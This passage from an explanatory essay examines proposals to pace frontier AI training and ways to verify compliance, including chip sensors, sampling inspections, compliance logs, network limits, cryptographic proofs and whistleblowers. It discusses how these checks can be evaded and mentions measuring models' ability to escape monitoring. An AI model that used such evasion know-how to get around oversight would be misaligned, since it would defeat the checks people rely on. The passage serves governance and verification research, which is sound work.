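4. A speed limit, such as a waiting period before a new model could help build its successors, would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

In the secret-run example, the first principle would require the company to produce a risk assessment when training starts. If regulators received it, they would know about the run and could stop it under the second principle. A company willing to hide a run might also skip the assessment, but the embedded evaluators would have a chance to notice.

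The fifth principle is the least developed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a more specific version, in which a government controls when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability. A regulator would still need a measure of capability that companies could not easily game, and Anthropic and OpenAI are still debating such a measure.

A common objection is that such a law would let China catch up. Amodei's answer is to combine the law with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on Chinese access to foreign data centres, and better protection of weights and research secrets. Mowshowitz agrees that the US has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But the objection would be much stronger if Congress and the administration slowed American companies without also tightening the controls.

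Others distrust Anthropic as the source of such proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei's September essay that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The November proposals partly answer this criticism because they would give the government power over Anthropic too. Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since a single company that defects can put the public at risk. Anthropic could still benefit from rules that hold back its competitors while it is ahead, so Congress has good reason to take advice from people who don't work for AI companies.

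An administration could also abuse a power to block training, for example by using it against a company it disliked, and secret rules would make this hard to detect. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. He also conceded in June that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well, and that a law written too early can miss the real risks. The reporting duties in his first principle would give regulators more information, but regulators would also need staff who could judge a training plan within days or weeks.

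Congress would also have to decide what happens to the state laws. The Trump administration prefers a single federal standard, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the federal law. Mowshowitz agrees with both positions. A weak federal law that replaced the state laws could leave officials with less information than they have now.

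*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI legislation a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything they pass, and that they are unlikely to find enough Republican votes to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

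## Checking from outside that a training run has stopped

A regulator with the power to stop a training run would still have to check whether the company had complied. A company can keep its plans and test results secret, but a frontier run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and those chips draw power, need cooling and exchange large amounts of data. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible.

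### Two ways to count operations

One way to estimate training compute starts from the model. For each token of text, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights). Two of them go into predicting the next token and four into working out how to adjust the weights:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. Some models use only part of their parameters to process each token, and only those parameters count in this calculation.

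The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and utilisation is 40%. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

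Outsiders rarely know a model's size, so they usually have to estimate its training compute from chips, dates and prices, and these estimates can be badly wrong. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. After Kaplan's post, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) halved his own estimate of the hardware behind one generation of Claude Opus, from about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000. A legal limit on training compute would also have to specify which operations count, because chips work much faster with less precise numbers.

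### What power meters and satellites miss

If each of the 100,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the data centre needs 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. Nobody can hide a site like that from satellites or from its electricity supplier. But the same chips can train a model one day and serve users the next, with similar total power use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

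A sensor on an individual chip can reveal more. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip most developers use, while it was idle, training or running a finished model. From examples of permitted work only, a program learned to flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short intervals in which the GPU was training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

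The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, sensors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, though, because a large training run would set off thousands at once. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work, since the program can miss training without any warning if that recording was corrupt. Somebody has to install the sensors inside the data centre, so the owner or the government must agree.

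Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from use. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which takes the same kind of computation as answering a user. An inspector who could see only that the chips were running a model would still need to find out whether its answers were being used for training.

### Shavit's plan from 2023

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for verifying limits on training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of a model's weights held in that chip's memory. The company would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Countries that make chips would track each one from the factory, so that nobody could secretly collect enough for a large run.

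Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and ask the company to match each saved copy to one of its recorded runs. A copy that matched no record would be evidence of a secret run.

Inspectors can examine a small sample of chips. If a share f of a company's chips took part in a secret run and inspectors examine n chips, the chance of finding at least one that took part is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Suppose the run used 10,000 of the company's 100,000 chips. Inspecting 30 gives a 96% chance of catching it, if every chip involved kept a usable copy. If the run used 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 300 for similar odds, but the company would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations.

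Timing is a bigger problem, because a run using all 100,000 chips takes 29 days and a company could finish it between two quarterly inspections. Inspectors might prove the breach afterwards, but Shavit notes that by then people could copy the weights without being detected. Enforcing a limit on training requires either continuous monitoring or inspections spaced closer together than the length of the shortest run that would break the limit.

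By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of suitable chips, many without the security features that Shavit's plan needs. Shavit presented the plan as a design with problems still to solve.

### What each method can prove

| Method | What it can prove | What it exposes | How ready it is | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and usage logs | Where known chips are and what their owner says they did | The size and division of a company's computing power | Companies could begin now, but strong audits are untested | Chips or jobs are missing or mislabelled |
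| Inspections | That the sampled chips show no trace of a banned run | Sites and equipment | Familiar from arms control; new for AI chips | Visits are too rare or miss hidden sites |
| Network limits | That separate groups of chips can't easily train one large model | Very little | Needs equipment that the owner can't alter | Training comes to need less communication |
| Re-running samples | That a declared run happened as recorded | Code, data and weights, unless protected | Research stage | Undeclared runs leave no record to test |
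| Cryptographic proofs | That a declared model did a particular computation | Almost nothing | Works on small models | Covers only the computations submitted |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever the insider saw | Possibly trade secrets | Usable now | Few people know, or none dares to speak |

**Registries and logs.** A registry records where chips are, and logs record how their owner used them. Larsen and Dean propose audited disclosures based on a log of every job, including its chip-hours, user, model and data, and whether a model's output feeds into training. Companies would publish a summary every two weeks, at first as part of their SB 53 frameworks, so that misreporting would carry a legal penalty.

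In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost every slowdown short of switching off the chips needs such disclosures, even a rule that only delays internal use of a model. Without them, a company could do the prohibited work on unmonitored computers.

Larsen and Dean concede that their basic system is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. An error that size may be small enough to check how a company divides its computing power, but it is too large to rule out a single training run. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 29-day run in the example costs about $140 million. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's computing bill at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. The run would be about 1.4% of that,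 so if the auditors' error were 6% of all computing power, four such runs could fit within that error.

**Network limits.** Chips that train one model together have to exchange updates constantly, while chips that serve users can work in small separate groups. Suppose a regulator limits each group's outside connection to one gigabit per second. If an update to a trillion-parameter model is two terabytes, sending it would take about four and a half hours, and a run with 100,000 updates would last around 50 years. The same connection could easily carry the text of ten thousand simultaneous conversations.

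Such a limit appeals to companies because it reveals nothing about their work, but it would become less effective if researchers found ways to train well with much less communication. A network tap, which records the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work, gives inspectors more information but also more secrets to protect.

**Re-running samples.** An inspector can repeat short stretches of a recorded training run and check whether each leads from one saved version of the model to the next. Suppose the record has 10,000 stretches and 5% are false. Repeating 100 of them, for 1% of the original compute, gives a 99% chance of finding a false one. If only one stretch is false, the chance is just 1%. Chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the inspector has to allow for some difference in the results. Testing for data and code designed to fool this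 method is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

A genuine record of one run does not rule out a second. To look for one, inspectors have to add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. In 30 days, the cluster in the example can perform about 10^26 operations. If the declared jobs account for 70% of them, the company has to show that the remaining capacity went unused.

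The inspector also needs a computer that both sides trust, because the company will not want its weights copied and the inspector will not want the company to control the results. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that the two sides guard together.

A company can in principle use a cryptographic proof to show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the weights or data. But full proofs are slow, and Shavit judged them impractical for frontier training. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose a faster check, in which the company commits to a record of the computation and then reveals randomly chosen parts of it. Their method cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds, but the language model they tested, Llama-2-7B, is very small by 2026 standards.

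Another approach compares compact fingerprints of a model's internal activity. One such method, Activation-DiFR, is listed on the website of MATS, a research training programme. It can almost always detect from two tokens of output that someone has run a version of the model with more coarsely rounded numbers.

Anthropic has committed to building a prototype of provable inference, which would sign a model's outputs so that others could reliably trace them to that model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods. Developers have their own reason to want such proof, because it would help them detect tampering by insiders. An auditor could also use it to confirm that the model in use is the one that outside evaluators tested.

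Signed outputs would help verify a pause only indirectly. If they accounted for 95% of the work a cluster could have done, at most 5% of its capacity would be left for secret training, but they would provide no evidence about chips elsewhere.

In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against relying mainly on checks that chips are running only permitted models. Such checks could support a complete pause on training. But if an agreement allows some training, for instance below a compute limit, inspectors must verify the training itself, which is technically harder.

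**Whistleblowers.** An employee can report a secret training run without any new technology. Suppose each person who knows about the run has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 87% if 200 people know, but only 18% if 20 do. As AI agents do more of the training work, fewer people may need to know. Insiders in an authoritarian state may also be less likely to report a run, because they may face far worse than losing their jobs.

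### Six layers instead of one

Because each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent layers. The three technical layers are security features built into chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Together, the six layers have to show that declared work follows the rules, that no chips in known data centres do undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

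If six layers each had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, together they would catch about 98% of violations. In practice, some would fail together. For example, a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

The researchers drew on earlier studies and 18 expert interviews. They found that governments could use the people-based layers with relatively little preparation, but that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until much more research had been done. More than a year later, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, by David (in Somerville) (2026), still describes the technical tools as not ready to deploy. David describes himself as a non-expert, but Kimpson's results, from tests on a single type of signal, do not contradict his assessment.

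Verification can also do harm, because inspectors could leak trade secrets and a government could use a monitoring system to control who may develop AI. Baker and colleagues propose limiting monitoring to very large collections of chips and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that works through the chips themselves.

### A fixed cap weakens every year

Even perfect verification would be of little use if it enforced the wrong limit. Training compute is the easiest quantity to limit, because inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run. But a given amount of compute produces a better model each year as training methods improve. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same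 point on X.

Kaplan disclosed that most 2026 Claude models stayed under 10^26 operations. According to backslashN, that figure includes reinforcement learning. A cap at that level would therefore have permitted most of the year's Claude models.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a company that stays under a cap of 10^26 can build after one year what would have taken 6 × 10^26 operations before, and after two years what would have taken 3.6 × 10^27. To keep capabilities where they are, a regulator would have to divide the cap by six every year, and the runs it would have to detect would become much smaller:

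| Years from now | Compute for a model that takes 10^26 operations today | Chips needed to train it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

Baker and colleagues designed their layers to oversee thousands of chips running for months. On these assumptions, a secret project could match today's 10^26-FLOP models with fewer chips than that in about two years. For this reason, backslashN called Kaplan's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and another commenter expected that a pause could not last as long as its advocates had assumed.

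The table probably exaggerates how quickly small projects catch up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient. A secret project that shrank its runs would therefore lose part of the benefit of such improvements. Progress might also slow if an agreement restricted research as well as training.

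Much also depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. The commenter who revised his estimate for Claude Opus pointed out that a claim about "most" models allows for Mythos and Fable, the most capable ones, having used more than 10^26. He guesses that the run Anthropic postponed to January will use about 1.5 × 10^27, which would take 100,000 of the example's chips over a year. A cap of 10^26 would still stop a run of that size, even if it allowed many capable models.

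### Limiting research instead of single runs

Better training methods come from experiments, which also need chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on all the computing power a company uses for capabilities research would therefore slow the improvements that undermine a cap on single runs.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from Ryan Greenblatt to show how much a cut in research compute might slow software progress. The model treats progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Suppose a company cuts the share of its computing power that goes to capabilities research from 64% to 15%, while its total computing power and research labour stay the same. Progress falls to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52% of its former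 pace. It falls proportionally less than research compute because the researchers would make better use of the chips they had left.

If the company's total computing power quadrupled in a year, 15% of the new total would almost equal 64% of the old one. A limit on research's share of compute slows a company compared with what it would otherwise have done, but a limit on the absolute amount is needed to keep research compute from growing.

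Either limit needs a definition of capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because leaving out work that speeds up AI is worse than including work that doesn't. They would exempt activities that use very little compute. Their approach makes the rule harder to game, but some safety research would count against the company's allowance.

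### Measuring the model instead

The alternative is to limit what a model can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) bases his proposed limits for developers partly on log-perplexity, which is the same as pretraining loss. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

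Pachocki expects OpenAI's models to gain further transformative abilities when they reach about 0.68 to 0.7, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). One milestone for passing a limit could be a successor to monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

Loss reflects better training methods as well as more compute, so a limit on loss would not loosen as training became more efficient. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers loss a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes a METR commentator who prefers it to compute alone for this reason.

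Pretraining loss also changes in ways that nobody can yet fully interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) shows that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. But *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that progress on other measures of capability has not sped up as much.

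Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't reflect the capability models gain from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss alone might therefore lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could create new alignment risks.

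Companies' scores are also hard to compare. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and Anthropic uses different data. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, one as 1,000 tokens and the other as 1,300. If the first has a loss of 0.70 per token, the second has a loss of 0.54 and looks much more capable. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, but the companies would still need to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

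Anthropic proposes instead to combine measures of a finished model's abilities, how well it can escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators inside the companies would take part. These measures are closer to the dangers people want to prevent, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

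A capability test can help decide how much training is safe, but it requires a model to test and an evaluator whom everyone trusts. Records of how many chips a company used, and for how long, can show whether it stayed within a compute limit, even during a run, but not whether the limit was low enough. A workable agreement would probably use capability test results to lower the compute limit at regular intervals. It would have to begin while the training runs that matter are still large enough for outsiders to detect.

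### A slowdown that rivals could verify

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, explains why a unilateral slowdown is so hard to sustain, for China as well as for the US. If both governments would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, good evidence that the other side is complying may be enough to keep them in it. If either would rather race while the other holds back, the agreement also needs a penalty.

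Proposals for a joint slowdown differ in where they would start. Amodei's three-step plan ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, and only as far as verification allows. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. But the project has since suggested starting with American companies, partly because this would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

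Supporters often point to nuclear arms control. As Shavit notes, the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, much as the same chips can serve users or train a dangerous model. Under the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors check that countries keep to peaceful uses. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, while 33 have nuclear power. Russia also let American inspectors randomly check its missiles, because it gained the same assurance about American ones.

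The comparison with nuclear weapons is encouraging about inspections, but what inspectors would have to find is harder to detect in AI. A thief can copy a model's weights in full and leave the original in place, which is impossible with enriched uranium. And if efficiency gains continue, training a model of the same capability would take roughly a sixth as much compute each year as the year before, so inspectors would have to detect smaller and smaller training runs.

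Baker and colleagues note that if a country refuses to cooperate with inspectors, other parties can presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Inspectors would then not have to prove what was happening inside a data centre they could not enter. The researchers also point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to quick cooperation, even between rivals. If an AI disaster had the same effect, governments would have only the verification tools that already existed.

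So far the US and China have agreed to talk. In September 2026 they established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two texts are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

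On 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. The American government also said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

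None of these announcements includes a limit on training, a list of data centres or a right to inspect them. The incident channel could still be useful, because a government that noticed a suspicious site could ask about it before assuming the worst. But that government would need some way to check the answer.

Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Verification could eventually help the two governments reach a deal on these exports. Shavit suggests, as do Baker and colleagues, that the US might be able to allow more sales for agreed purposes if it could check how Chinese companies used American chips. China would then have a reason to admit inspectors, and each chip sold under such a deal could enter a registry from the start.

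According to David (in Somerville), if the two countries agreed to stop training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors, satellites and similar means to check. It is much easier to verify that a data centre is switched off than that it is only serving users, but a shutdown would also cut off the people and businesses that depend on it. With better verification tools, the countries could turn the data centres back on to run existing models while training remained halted.
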